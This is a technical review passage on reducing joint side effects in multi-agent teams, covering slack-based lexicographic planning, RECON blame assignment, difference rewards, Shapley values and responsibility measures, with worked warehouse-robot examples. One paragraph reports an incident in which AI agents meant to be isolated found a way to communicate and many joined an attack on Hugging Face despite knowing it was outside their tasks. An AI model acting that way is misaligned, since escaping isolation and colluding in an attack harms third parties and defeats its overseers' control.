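Choudhury and colleagues rank the agents' own rewards above avoiding side effects, whereas the considerate reward sets an exchange rate between the two. Among the ways of doing its task well enough, each agent chooses one that causes fewer side effects. This is a lexicographic ordering, named after the way dictionaries sort words by the first letter and look at the second only to break ties.

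The idea comes from *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020), which studies single agents. The longer account, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), describes a robot that pushes a box across a room and dirties a rug because nobody included the rug in its model. The researchers prefer to rank the two objectives rather than add them, because task time and the cost of cleaning a rug have different units and the right weights for a sum are hard to find. Keeping the objectives separate also prevents new information about side effects from corrupting the part of the model that already works.

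A strict ranking would rarely help the rug, because the robot could avoid it only if the clean route was exactly as fast. The researchers therefore give the robot a slack δ, the largest loss in expected task reward that it may accept in order to reduce side effects. Let Q₁(s, a) be the task reward that the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then does its best for the task. The actions left for the second objective are those with

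max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ η, where η = (1 − γ)δ.

The maximum is over all actions a′ that the robot could take in s. The factor 1 − γ spreads the slack over the whole run, because a robot that gave up η at every step forever would lose η + γη + γ²η + … = δ.

Suppose a robot with a shelf has to choose between the corridor, which takes ten steps, and a detour, which takes twelve. It loses one point per step, and the discount factor is γ = 0.95, the value used in the experiments. The corridor is then worth about −8.0 and the detour about −9.2, so the robot loses about 1.2 more points by taking the detour.

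| Slack δ | Loss allowed in one decision, η | Actions left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | corridor |
| 8 | 0.4 | corridor |
| 24 | 1.2 | corridor, detour |

Even with a slack of 8, equal to the value of the whole task, the robot is not allowed to take a two-step detour. The rule protects the task even if the robot deviates at every step, so a robot that needs to deviate only once can use just a twentieth of its slack. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the slack this way can be conservative.

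Saisubramanian and colleagues also give a procedure for finding the smallest slack that would avoid all side effects. It solves the task once normally and once with all harmful actions disabled, then takes the difference in value. If the task is impossible without the harmful actions, the side effects are unavoidable and the slack is infinite. In the example, the slack would be 1.2. This is correct for the whole route, but the rule for single decisions would turn it into an allowance of 0.06 and forbid the detour.

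The procedure is hard to extend to several agents. Entering the corridor is harmful only if another robot enters it too, which leaves no obvious list of actions to disable. Also, a side effect that one robot can't avoid alone may be avoidable if the others cooperate.

A ranking also makes an agent use as much of its slack as it can, even if this achieves little. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe an agent that could avoid all side effects by giving up half of its task value, or give up a quarter and incur a penalty of three. Many users would prefer the second option, but an agent with a slack of one half will choose the first. The slack limits how much task value the agent gives up, but doesn't account for whether the sacrifice is worthwhile, so the designer still has to make the comparison that the ranking was supposed to avoid.

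### Learning the penalty and agreeing who gives way

The agents in Choudhury and colleagues' method start with no information about the joint penalty. To provide it, a simulator collects a person's approval or disapproval of joint actions. It can pick combinations of states and actions at random, or show the person what the agents do when they mostly follow their original policies. Approved combinations get a penalty of zero, and disapproved ones get a fixed positive penalty. A random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, then estimates the penalty for combinations the person has not seen.

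The next step depends on an interaction graph, which the designer supplies. Each link in the graph joins a small group of agents that can cause side effects together, and the joint penalty is the sum of the groups' penalties:

R_N(s, a) = Σ R_l(s_l, a_l), summed over the groups l.

The graph keeps the calculations small. If seven robots stand in a row, each has five actions, and only neighbours can jointly disturb anyone, the team has six pairs to consider, with 25 joint actions each. Without the graph, it would have to compare 5⁷ = 78,125 joint actions in every state.

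The researchers call the learning method coordinated lexicographic Q-learning. At each step,

1. every agent removes the actions that would exceed its slack, using what it has learned about its own task;
2. it sends the remaining actions to the agents in its groups;
3. the agents exchange messages to find the joint action with the lowest expected total penalty;
4. they act, and one delegate in each group updates the group's estimate of future penalties.

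The third step is a distributed constraint optimisation problem, in which each agent controls one choice and communicates with its neighbours to search for the best combination. Suppose the detour is acceptable for robot A's task but not for robot B's. A then offers both routes, and B offers only the corridor. The delegate estimates a penalty of 10 if both take the corridor, so A takes the detour. Neither robot has to reveal its model of its task.

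If the detour is acceptable for B too, three of the four combinations have no penalty. The formula for the joint action ranks these three equally, even though one of them sends both robots the long way round. Saisubramanian and colleagues' single-agent procedure breaks such ties in favour of the task. A team would need a similar rule, and probably another to decide whose task should suffer when either robot could give way.

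### Noisy boxes and crowded corridors

Choudhury and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In the first, each robot pushes a box to a goal in its own area as quickly as possible. Some floors make a loud noise when neighbouring robots push boxes on them at the same time, with a penalty of 10. The researchers compared three methods:

- coordinated learning, as described above;
- an equal split, in which the robots don't communicate and each learns from an equal share of its group's penalty;
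- individual penalties, in which each robot learns alone from a penalty function that the researchers assume to be available for it.

With six robots, coordinated learning removed about 60 percent of the side effects and the equal split about 50 percent, while the average task value stayed within 90 percent of the original. Coordinated learning did best with seven robots, where it removed 90 percent of the side effects. It removed more than the other two methods for every team size from four to seven.

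The robots sacrificed much more of their task performance to reach the 90 percent. The next table shows the average slack they used in these tests. Each robot had a slack of 100 percent, presumably of its task value, since the researchers measure slack that way elsewhere in the paper.

| Robots | Coordinated learning | Equal split | Individual penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.06% | 6.63% | 0.98% |
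| 5 | 7.25% | 7.45% | 5.23% |
| 6 | 2.57% | 9.47% | 3.65% |
| 7 | 35.91% | 45.65% | 26.36% |

Choudhury and colleagues conclude that their method reduces side effects without using much slack. This is fair for four to six robots, but with seven, the robots used more than a third of it, and one robot used 45 percent. The seven-robot test was also the only one with 7 × 7 squares of floor per robot, while the others had 5 × 5. The jump may therefore be due more to the larger floor than to the seventh robot, and the 90 percent is not good evidence that the method improves as teams grow.

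Coordination also seems to spread the burden more evenly. With four robots, the equal split left one robot using 21.6 percent of its slack and the other three using less than 4 percent each. Under coordinated learning, no robot used more than about 7 percent.

In the second simulation, five robots paint walls in a building with narrow corridors. More than one robot in a corridor causes congestion, with a penalty of 5, or 10 if a person is nearby. Coordinated learning tended to beat the equal split only when the permitted slack exceeded 40 percent of the task value, although the robots used less than 5 percent. One would expect this gap from the rule in the detour example.

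These results assume a perfect source of penalties. When the robots had to learn from a person's approvals instead, enough random questions worked about as well as the perfect source in the box-pushing simulation, but questions about the robots' usual behaviour gave erratic results because they revealed little about combinations that the robots seldom tried. In the painting simulation, both kinds of question eventually halved the side effects. The researchers assumed that the person never makes a mistake, which is optimistic when the person must judge whether seven simultaneous actions are acceptable together.

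All these figures are averages over five random layouts, and the largest team had seven robots. The test graphs were all trees, which have no loops. The researchers used Max-Sum, a message-passing algorithm that finds the best joint action on a tree but may not on a graph with loops. Rustagi and Saisubramanian object that distributed constraint optimisation becomes intractable for large problems. They keep the Dec-MDP and the ranking of objectives, but divide the joint penalty among the robots according to what each could have changed, so that each robot can plan alone.

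### Testing the assumptions

Choudhury and colleagues assume that each agent's original policy is harmless when the agent acts alone. Rustagi and Saisubramanian relax this to "no (or negligible)" side effects. This is more realistic, since even a single shelf makes the corridor less convenient. Harms that are partly individual and partly joint are probably common. A designer could handle them by adding one-agent groups to the graph, but the method would then no longer address only joint harm.

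Knowing that each agent is harmless alone is also a weak guarantee that they will be harmless together. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) defines a system as unsafe if any of its agents ever requests a program from a dangerous set, and constructs pairs of agents that are each safe alone on every input but unsafe together. One agent in the pair never requests anything, and the other stops without doing harm unless another agent is present. The construction is mathematical, so it shows that such pairs are possible, not that they are common. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) gives a more ordinary example, in which agents that would not spread misinformation independently may still amplify false beliefs as a group.

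The second assumption is that the groups causing side effects are much smaller than the team. It holds for noise between neighbours, but not for a power supply that fails only when twenty robots charge at once. A group of twenty robots with five actions each has about 95 trillion joint actions, so the graph would save nothing. The graph's links must also be known in advance and stay the same. This condition is easy to meet when every robot has its own area, but in a warehouse, almost any two robots might meet in a corridor. Choudhury and colleagues leave changing groups to future work.

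The method also requires side effects to appear immediately, so that the penalty depends only on the current joint state and action. This excludes many of the harms that motivated research on side effects on other agents. Suppose there are three eggs in a fridge and the next cook needs two. If one roommate takes an egg, enough remain, but if two roommates take one each, the next cook has too few. Nobody notices until the next cook opens the fridge. A designer could add the number of eggs to the state and apply a penalty when it falls below two, but only after recognising that eggs matter. To penalise floor wear from months of traffic, the state would have to include a record of all the robots' past trips.

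Finally, the harm must be undesirable but not catastrophic. Putting the task first makes sense only under this assumption, because a robot with no slack left will accept any amount of harm to avoid losing one more point. For dangerous side effects, a designer would need something closer to Weld and Etzioni's constraints, which make a program refuse the task. Saisubramanian and colleagues also accept that safety-critical side effects can justify taking a system out of service.

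All four assumptions depend on team members wanting to reduce the joint penalty, but agents that work for different people may not want to. *Worse Together* (2026) reports that giving each user a separate agent can worsen results for the whole group when the agents share resources. A leader could coordinate them, but groups that form on their own don't always have one.

An incident in July 2026 breaks most of these assumptions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the research organisation METR, describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. The group was large, and the harm developed over several days and was far more serious than a blocked corridor.

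The attack was a joint side effect in the broad sense, because nobody had asked for it and the agents did things together that they could not have done alone. It doesn't fit the narrower model, in which agents cause harm because they don't know how their actions combine. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks, so better information about the joint penalty would not necessarily have stopped them. Coordinated learning also depends on agents telling each other what they can do and agreeing on a joint action, but in this case communication between the agents made the harm possible.

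## Dividing a joint penalty by what each agent could have changed

The robots in Choudhury and colleagues' method exchange messages until they agree on a joint action. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems using Blame Assignment*, a poster about their algorithm RECON, Rustagi and Saisubramanian object that robots can't communicate in every setting. RECON instead gives each robot its own penalty, so that the robot can plan without knowing what the others will do.

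### One monitor and many planners

RECON works in four steps:

1. Each robot computes the best policy for its own task and ignores side effects.
2. A central program, the monitor, collects these policies and calculates the joint penalty that they would produce together.
3. If the penalty exceeds a tolerance set by the designer, a second central program, the blame resolver, divides it among the robots.
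4. Each robot plans again, with its task as the first objective and its own penalty as the second.

In the experiments the tolerance was zero, so any harm led to the third and fourth steps. The ranking in the last step is the lexicographic ordering Choudhury and colleagues also use.

The penalty has to be divided because people tend to report this kind of harm as a single fact about the whole team. A worker who can't get through a corridor knows it is blocked, but not how much each robot contributed. Dividing the penalty also keeps the computation manageable. If 100 robots can each carry a large shelf, a small shelf or nothing, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations of loads. RECON changes one robot's load at a time, which leaves 200 alternatives to any given combination.

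### Changing the shelf but not the position

To find a robot's share, the blame resolver compares the actual joint state with alternatives that Rustagi and Saisubramanian call counterfactual neighbours. These differ from the actual state only in features that cause the harm and that the robot controls. The team must also have been able to reach them from its starting point.

In the warehouse, only the size of the shelf varies. The robot's position stays the same because the harm depends on how many robots in the corridor have large shelves, and we would learn little about that by moving one robot around the building. Leaving position out also saves work, because on a floor of 400 squares with three possible loads, each robot would otherwise have 1,200 combinations of position and load to check.

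This choice gives "could have changed" an odd meaning. Each simulated warehouse robot has specific shelves to deliver, so a robot with a large shelf can't take a small one instead. It may be able to use another route or wait until the corridor is empty, but the comparison leaves out both options. The counterfactual therefore measures how much the shelf contributes to the blockage. The robot must plan again to determine whether it can reduce that contribution.

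### The two formulas

Let R_N(s) be the joint penalty in joint state s, R_N\* the highest joint penalty possible in any state, and Mᵢ(s) the lowest joint penalty among robot i's counterfactual neighbours. The first formula gives each robot a raw score:

bᵢ(s) = ½ · [R_N\* + ε + R_N(s) − Mᵢ(s)].

The second turns the scores into blame:

Bᵢ(s) = R_N(s) · bᵢ(s) / Σⱼ bⱼ(s), where the sum is over all the robots.

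The difference R_N(s) − Mᵢ(s) is the amount by which the robot could have lowered the penalty on its own. It is negative if every alternative would have raised the penalty. Since it always lies between −R_N\* and R_N\*, adding R_N\* and halving the result gives a score between 0 and R_N\*. The small number ε, set to 0.0001 in the experiments, prevents division by zero. The second formula makes the shares add up to the joint penalty.

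Suppose two robots carry large shelves through a corridor and a third carries a small one. The joint penalty is 10 ln(N + 1) for N large shelves, and each robot could have carried a large shelf, a small one or nothing. The penalty is 6.93 for one large shelf, 10.99 for two and 13.86 for three, so R_N\* is 13.86.

| | Robots 1 and 2 (large shelves) | Robot 3 (small shelf) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint penalty | 10.99 | 10.99 |
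| Lowest penalty the robot could have achieved alone | 6.93 | 10.99 |
| Difference | 4.05 | 0 |
| Raw score bᵢ | 8.96 | 6.93 |
| Blame Bᵢ | 3.96 each | 3.06 |

Robot 3 adds nothing to the penalty but receives 28 percent of the blame.

### Why the third robot gets blame

The cause is the constant R_N\* in the first formula. It starts every robot's score at 6.93, before counting the difference that robot could have made. Even a robot that could have removed the highest possible penalty by itself would score only 13.86, twice robot 3's score.

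As Rustagi and Saisubramanian say, their formula penalises agents already making their best efforts less than the others, but in a large team the gap becomes very small. Suppose two robots in a team of 25 carry large shelves and 23 carry small ones, and any of them could have carried a large shelf in the corridor. The highest possible penalty is now 32.58. The two robots with large shelves receive about 0.49 points each, and the other 23 receive about 0.44 each. Together, the robots with small shelves therefore bear 91 percent of the blame, although they add nothing to the penalty.

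The constant handles negative differences. If robot 3 had to carry some shelf, its only alternative would be a large one, which would raise the penalty to 13.86. Its difference would be −2.88, and its blame would fall from 3.06 to 2.58. Without the constant, its score would be negative. A designer could also avoid negative scores by counting negative differences as zero and adding only the tiny ε. Robots 1 and 2 would then receive 5.49 points each, and robot 3 almost none.

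Even the tiny ε would be enough for the earlier case, where three large shelves block a corridor and no robot could clear it by leaving alone. All three differences are zero, so either constant makes the formulas split the penalty equally, which gives each robot a reason to leave. But if the robots replan together, all three may leave, even though the worker could have got past one of them.

### What the undeserved blame does

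The fourth step attaches robot 3's blame to its own state, so carrying a small shelf through the corridor now has a penalty of 3.06. If another route is just as short, robot 3 has a reason to take it, even though this doesn't help the worker. If the designer allows the robot some slack, it may use that slack to take a longer route, which doesn't help the worker either.

The blame doesn't encourage robot 3 to do anything worse, though. If it carried a large shelf instead, its blame would rise to 4.62. Robots 1 and 2 have the right incentive, but it is weak. If robot 1 carried nothing, its blame would fall by 1.98, while the joint penalty would fall by 4.05. An agent that combined its blame with its task reward, as a considerate agent does with other agents' values, would therefore give the harm too little weight. This matters less under RECON's ranking, because the robot never trades the penalty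 against its task.

The undeserved blame also leaves the order of the robots unchanged, because the constant is the same for all of them. The robots that could have lowered the penalty most still have the highest scores. The order matters because Rustagi and Saisubramanian usually let only part of the team replan, starting with the most blamed robots. If two of the three robots in the example replan, they will be the two with large shelves. But if half of the 25 robots replan, at least ten of them will have added nothing.

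### When the robots change course

The first round of blame covers only what happens under the original policies. Suppose the warehouse has two equally short corridors, and two robots carrying large shelves both plan to use the left one. The blame resolver gives each robot a penalty for the left corridor but none for the right one, because neither robot has been there. Both then switch to the right corridor and block it instead.

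Running RECON again would reveal the new blockage, but the next round might send both robots back. Repeated rounds also take a lot of computation, so Rustagi and Saisubramanian use supervised learning instead. In their method, called generalised RECON, a program is trained on examples, the blame values from the first round, and learns to predict blame from a few features of a robot's state. In the warehouse, these features are the size of the shelf, the stage of the delivery and whether the robot is in a narrow corridor. Position isn't among them, so a penalty learned in the left corridor also applies in the right one. In one version, the training examples also include counterfactual states, such as robot 3 with a large shelf.

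The learned penalty still can't account for whether other agents will be in the corridor. In the example with three robots, the blame for carrying a large shelf there is 2.97 if the other two shelves are small, 3.96 if one of them is large and 4.62 if both are. The robot's own state is the same in all three cases, so it has to use a single prediction for all of them. With Generalised RECON, robots therefore learn to keep large shelves out of narrow corridors in general, which is sensible but doesn't help two robots take turns. If both corridors are the same and there is no third route, both robots have the same penalty everywhere and no reason to separate.

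The designer also helps a good deal by choosing the features, since anyone who picks shelf size and corridors as inputs has already worked out what causes the blockage.

### Results in three simulations

The simulations used five layouts in each of three environments:

- In the salp environment, underwater robots modelled on salps (barrel-shaped sea animals that often swim in chains) collect chemical samples from a seabed of 20 × 20 squares. Chemical residue may float around them, and several robots carrying samples close to coral can damage it.
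- In Overcooked, robots make tomato and onion soup in a kitchen of 15 × 15 squares. A fifth of the robots clean and the others cook. The garbage bins smell and attract flies, so the robots should keep anything used for the soup away from them.
- In the warehouse, robots fetch shelves, take them to a counter and bring them back. The side effect is again a corridor blocked by large shelves.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested environments with 25 robots each and varied the share that replanned from 10 to 100 percent. RECON reduced the side effects without changing most of the robots' policies, and they chose 50 percent for the next tests. In some cases harm remained even when all 25 robots replanned, because some tasks can't be done optimally without causing it. Rustagi and Saisubramanian attribute this to the problem rather than to RECON. But the remaining harm depends on how strictly the robots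 put their tasks first, and a designer who allowed more slack could probably remove some of it.

In tests with different team sizes, RECON and both generalised versions had lower joint penalties in all three environments than the original policies, an adapted form of the considerate reward, and the difference reward, which is another rule for dividing a penalty. The tests did not include Choudhury and colleagues' coordinated learning, in which robots negotiate. The results therefore show that RECON can handle far more robots than that method (up to 100, compared with seven), but not whether it prevents as much harm.

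The next table gives the average time in minutes to solve problems with 100 robots.

| Method | Salp | Overcooked | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted considerate reward | 1.1 | 121.3 | 9.1 |
| Difference reward | 2.9 | 174.4 | 10.0 |
| RECON | 4.0 | 205.1 | 12.4 |
| Generalised, without counterfactual examples | 5.5 | 254.4 | 16.1 |
| Generalised, with counterfactual examples | 5.7 | 288.0 | 19.0 |

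Planning time grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots, which is the main advantage of letting each robot plan alone. Times differed between environments mainly because of the environments rather than the methods, since even the fastest method took two hours in Overcooked. The most thorough version of RECON took 40 to 53 percent longer than the basic one. All planning happens before the robots start work, so a delay of a few hours may be acceptable in a warehouse whose layout rarely changes, but it would be a problem if new orders changed the robots' tasks every few minutes.

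### A penalty that starts with the first robot

All three simulations calculate the harm with a logarithmic formula:

R_N(s) = Σ_d Σ_k β_k · log(α_d · N_k + 1).

Here d is a feature such as shelf size, k is one of its values (e.g. *large*), and N_k is the number of robots with that value. The designer chooses β_k, which sets how serious the harm is, and α_d, which sets how quickly the harm grows with more robots. The example with three robots uses this formula with β = 10 and α = 1.

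Rustagi and Saisubramanian chose a logarithm because this kind of harm levels off. If ten robots are already blocking a corridor, an eleventh makes hardly any difference. In the example, the eleventh large shelf would add only 0.87 to the penalty.

But because the penalty is logarithmic, the first robot does the most harm. The first large shelf adds 6.93, the second 4.05 and the third 2.88. This makes the penalty a poor fit for a method meant for robots that do little or no harm alone. It also makes the problem easier, because a robot can always lower the penalty by keeping its own large shelf out of the corridor, whatever the others do. A penalty that stayed at zero until the second large shelf arrived would better test whether dividing blame can solve a problem that robots only cause together.

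### Two robots on a real floor

Rustagi and Saisubramanian also tried their method on two TurtleBots, small wheeled robots common in research labs. Their paper describes the test as a version of the salp environment, while their project page describes it as a warehouse where the robots carry boxes of different sizes. The layout made it impossible to avoid every harmful state. The table shows how often the robots were in a harmful state, with the standard deviation.

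| Method | Harmful states |
|---|---|
| Original policies | 40.3% ± 5.4 |
| Difference reward | 38.9% ± 6.7 |
| Adapted considerate reward | 46.8% ± 4.8 |
| Generalised RECON with counterfactual examples | 10.3% ± 5.3 |

The gap between generalised RECON and the other methods is large compared with the variation between runs. The test shows that the computed policies also work on physical robots, at least with two robots and one map. However, according to the project page, the penalty applies when "either or both robots" carry boxes over the marked places, so one robot can cause the harm alone. The robots learned to avoid these places, but a separate penalty for each robot could also have taught them this. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well RECON divides the blame for harm that needs two robots.

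The result for the considerate reward is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Rustagi and Saisubramanian changed the method so that several agents could use it at once. Their version gives robot i the reward

α₁ · Rᵢ / R\* + α₂ · [R_N(s) − Bᵢ(s)] / R_N\*,

where Rᵢ is its task reward and R\* the highest task reward it can get. The second part replaces what others can expect to obtain with the blame assigned to the rest of the team. In the example with three robots, this amount is 7.03 for each robot with a large shelf and 7.92 for the robot with the small one. If it works as a penalty, the robot that does no harm has the largest. Rustagi and Saisubramanian themselves explain the poor result by saying that each robot is less careful in a small team because its penalty is lower.

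The original considerate reward has no such term, and its version for agents that act simultaneously uses the other agents' own rewards. Alamdari and colleagues also count passive parts of the environment, such as waterways, among the "others" that an agent should consider. A closer test would have given the coral or the human worker its own reward function and let the robots take it into account. The 46.8 percent figure does not measure how such robots would have done.

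### What the monitor has to know

Although each robot plans alone, RECON depends on a central program that has every robot's policy and can calculate the penalty for any joint state. To find out how much robot 1 contributed, the blame resolver needs the penalty for one large shelf in the corridor as well as for two, even if the corridor has never contained just one. Observing harm is therefore not enough, and someone has to provide a formula that also covers joint states that haven't occurred.

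The formula also includes the highest possible penalty, and an error in that value changes the shares. If the designer in the example allows for a disaster twice as bad as three large shelves, and it never occurs, R_N\* rises from 13.86 to 27.73, and the blame becomes 3.82 for each robot with a large shelf and 3.34 for robot 3. The higher the designer sets the worst-case penalty, the closer RECON comes to splitting the penalty equally.

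Robots might learn the penalty from people, as in coordinated learning. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a method for a single robot. The robot can ask for several kinds of feedback, such as approval of an action, a correction or a demonstration. It chooses between them partly by how much time and effort each would take the person, and uses the answers to estimate how bad different side effects are. The method assumes that the feedback is immediate and accurate.

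Accurate feedback is harder to get for a team, and dividing the blame correctly would also require people to judge combinations they have never seen. Learning one number for the whole team and then dividing it could spread one person's mistake across all the robots.

### Robots that get in each other's way

Like coordinated learning, RECON assumes that robots never obstruct each other, which becomes less plausible as the team grows. The Overcooked kitchens each have 225 squares, so 100 robots would occupy almost half of them. Real robots in such a kitchen would spend much of their time waiting for each other. So although the run times show that the computer can plan for 100 robots, the robots might not be able to carry out those plans.

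Rustagi and Saisubramanian want to extend their method to closely connected tasks, and to teams in which robots with different skills help each other avoid harm. *Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, 2025), a doctoral thesis outline, adds to these goals environments that change over time and that the robots can only partly observe. A penalty computed before the robots start work would be less useful there, because corridors that are crowded in the morning may be empty in the afternoon.

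The thesis also presents RECON as part of a broader approach in which the order of a robot's objectives depends on the situation. For example, a warehouse robot could prioritize its delivery on an empty floor and avoiding congestion where many people work. This would help when a robot that always puts its task first can't avoid harm. But changing the order can trap a robot. If the shortest route leads through a crowded area, the robot drives towards it to save time. Once it enters, avoiding congestion comes first, so it turns back. Outside the area, the delivery comes first again, so it heads back in.

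Rustagi and co-workers have a method that finds and removes such loops. It first plans separately for each situation and combines the results, then checks whether the robot can still reach its goal from every state. If the robot can't, the method keeps the actions for the more important situations and changes the others, revising the more important ones only if that fails. In the example, it would first look for a route around the crowded area. The method handles one robot at a time. How to divide the blame when robots with different priorities obstruct each other is still an open question.

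## Other rules for dividing blame and what each guarantees

When a worker finds a corridor blocked by two robots with large shelves, asking which robot is to blame can mean three things:

- cause: whose shelf blocked the corridor?
- prevention: who could have kept it clear at a reasonable cost?
- incentive: whose penalty should rise so that the robots behave better next time?

The answers can differ. For example, a robot whose only route leads through the corridor helped cause the blockage but couldn't have prevented it, and a higher penalty would not change its behaviour. RECON uses blame as an incentive but calculates it from what each robot could have prevented. In the example with three robots, it still assigns blame to the robot whose small shelf does no harm. Several older rules avoid this, but each lacks some other desirable property.

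### What one robot adds

A robot's marginal contribution is the joint penalty minus what the penalty would be without that robot. In the corridor, the penalty is 0 for no large shelves, 6.93 for one and 10.99 for two. Removing either large shelf therefore lowers it by 4.05, and removing the small one changes nothing. The contributions add up to 8.11 rather than 10.99, because the rule treats each large shelf as if it had arrived second and so blames no robot for the extra harm done by the first.

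In reinforcement learning, this idea is called the difference reward. *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines it as

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ),

where G is the result for the whole team, z is the joint state or action, and z₋ᵢ is the same without agent i's contribution. It answers the question of incentive. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, call a reward *factored* if it ranks an agent's actions in the same order as the team's reward does, with everyone else's actions fixed. The difference reward is factored because agent i cannot influence G(z₋ᵢ). If robot 1 leaves its large shelf behind, its own penalty falls by as much as the joint penalty, which is not the case under RECON.

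The other aim is to make the signal easier to learn from. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes 168 agents deciding which night to go to a bar. If they all receive the same reward, each agent can hardly tell what difference its choice made. Rewarding each agent with the group's result minus the result without that agent removes much of the noise from the other 167.

The designer still has to decide what "without" means. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) replaces the agent's action with a default one and warns that the choice of default can be a problem. The aristocrat utility instead compares the result with the average over the actions the agent might have taken under its current policy. If robot 1 carries a large shelf half the time and a small one otherwise, its penalty is 2.03 with the large shelf and −2.03 with the small one. The gap is still 4.05, so the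 incentive stays the same. Either version needs a formula for the joint penalty, as RECON does, or a simulator that can replay the situation.

Marginal contribution is less suited to deciding who caused the harm. Suppose the worker can get past one large shelf but not two, so the penalty jumps from 0 to 10 when the second arrives. With two large shelves, each robot's marginal contribution is 10, so the total blame is 20, twice the actual harm. With three, no robot could clear the way alone, so none receives any blame.

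Deshmukh and colleagues use a related method to train teams of language models that act one after another. The method fits the team's reward as a sum of separate contributions. On science questions, it reduced training regret (the reward lost while learning) by 17 percent compared with the best similar method. Such a sum cannot represent a harm that appears only when two agents act together, so the researchers also tried a version with terms for pairs of agents, in a small game where only the combination of actions matters. All of these tests measured success at the task.

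### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 for sharing the gains of cooperation. It accounts for the missing points by averaging what each agent adds over every order in which the agents could arrive. Robot 1 adds 6.93 if it arrives before robot 2 and 4.05 if it arrives after, so its share is 5.49, as is robot 2's. Robot 3 adds nothing in any order, so its share is 0. The total is 10.99.

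The next table compares the rules under the original penalty and under the one that jumps to 10.

| Rule | Original penalty, two large shelves and one small | Jump to 10, two large and one small | Jump to 10, three large |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECON | 3.96, 3.96, 3.06 | 4, 4, 2 | 3.33 each |
| Marginal contribution | 4.05, 4.05, 0 | 10, 10, 0 | 0 each |
| Shapley value | 5.49, 5.49, 0 | 5, 5, 0 | 3.33 each |

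The Shapley value divides a harm that has already happened most sensibly, but it gives a less accurate incentive. Under the original penalty, robot 1 saves 5.49 points by leaving its shelf behind, although this reduces the harm by only 4.05. With the jump and two large shelves, it saves only 5 points by preventing a harm of 10.

Its main drawback is that it needs the joint penalty for every subset of the robots, which means 8 subsets for three robots, about 34 million for 25, and about 10³⁰ for 100. Rustagi and Saisubramanian list it as unscalable for this reason and did not test it. In their simulations, however, computation would not be a serious problem, because the penalty depends only on how many robots have each relevant feature, such as a large shelf. Robots with the same feature are interchangeable, so N robots with large shelves would each get 10 ln(N + 1)/N, provided that robots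 without one add no harm. In the team of 25 with two large shelves, the two robots carrying them would each get 5.49 points, and the other 23, which bear most of the blame under RECON, would get none.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains teams of language-model agents using credit based on the Shapley value. The credit rewards agents for contributing to a correct result, not for avoiding harm to others.

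### Degrees of responsibility

Both rules divide an amount, but sometimes the question is only whether an agent caused an outcome and how much the agent mattered. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that agent. An agent that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

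If a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, any supporter could have changed the result by switching, so N is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other supporters would have to switch before one more switch could change the result, so each has a degree of 1/6. At 1001 to 0, the degree is 1/501. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that this matches, at least qualitatively, how people assign responsibility.

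In the corridor where two large shelves block the way, both robots have a degree of 1. With three large shelves, one robot would have to leave before the outcome depended on either of the others, so each has a degree of 1/2. The degrees add up to 2 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, so they can't be used directly as shares of a penalty. However, all three robots in the second case count as causes under this measure, which they do not under marginal contribution.

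An agent's degree of responsibility depends on which alternatives the model allows. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers two voters who control blocks of 8 and 3 votes and support the same candidate. The voter with 3 votes has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 if the other voter could have split their block 4 to 4. If blocks can't be split, the voter with 8 votes decides the outcome alone, and the voter with 3 has no responsibility.

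Chockler and Halpern use "blame" differently, to mean the degree of responsibility that an agent should have expected, before acting, to bear. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, yet each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose a robot is about to carry a large shelf into the corridor, and there is a 60 percent chance of finding no other large shelf there, a 30 percent chance of one and a 10 percent chance of two. Its blame for blocking the worker is then 0.3 · 1 + 0.1 · 1/2 = 0.35. But a robot whose model doesn't include the worker expects no blockage, so it has no blame by this definition. Chockler and Halpern also allow agents to be judged by what they *should* have known, as courts may do with a doctor who overlooks a drug's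 side effects. With warehouse robots, this standard seems to apply to the designer. The definition still leaves out intentions and the drawbacks of the alternatives.

### Groups that could have coordinated

Cost enters in Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, which addresses the question of prevention. They start from a 2018 definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner for single agents. For each alternative action, an agent's blameworthiness is

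(reduction in the probability of harm) · (N − extra cost)/N,

and the agent's overall degree is the highest value over all alternatives. N must be larger than any possible cost, and a larger N makes cost less of an excuse. If a robot believes that a detour would reduce the chance of a blockage from 90 to 40 percent at an extra cost of 2, and N = 10, its blameworthiness is 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.4.

This works badly for groups. In Friedenberg and Halpern's example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, concludes that holding back would achieve nothing, and overfishes too. Each has a blameworthiness close to 0, although together they destroy the fish stock. The three robots in the blocked corridor are in the same position.

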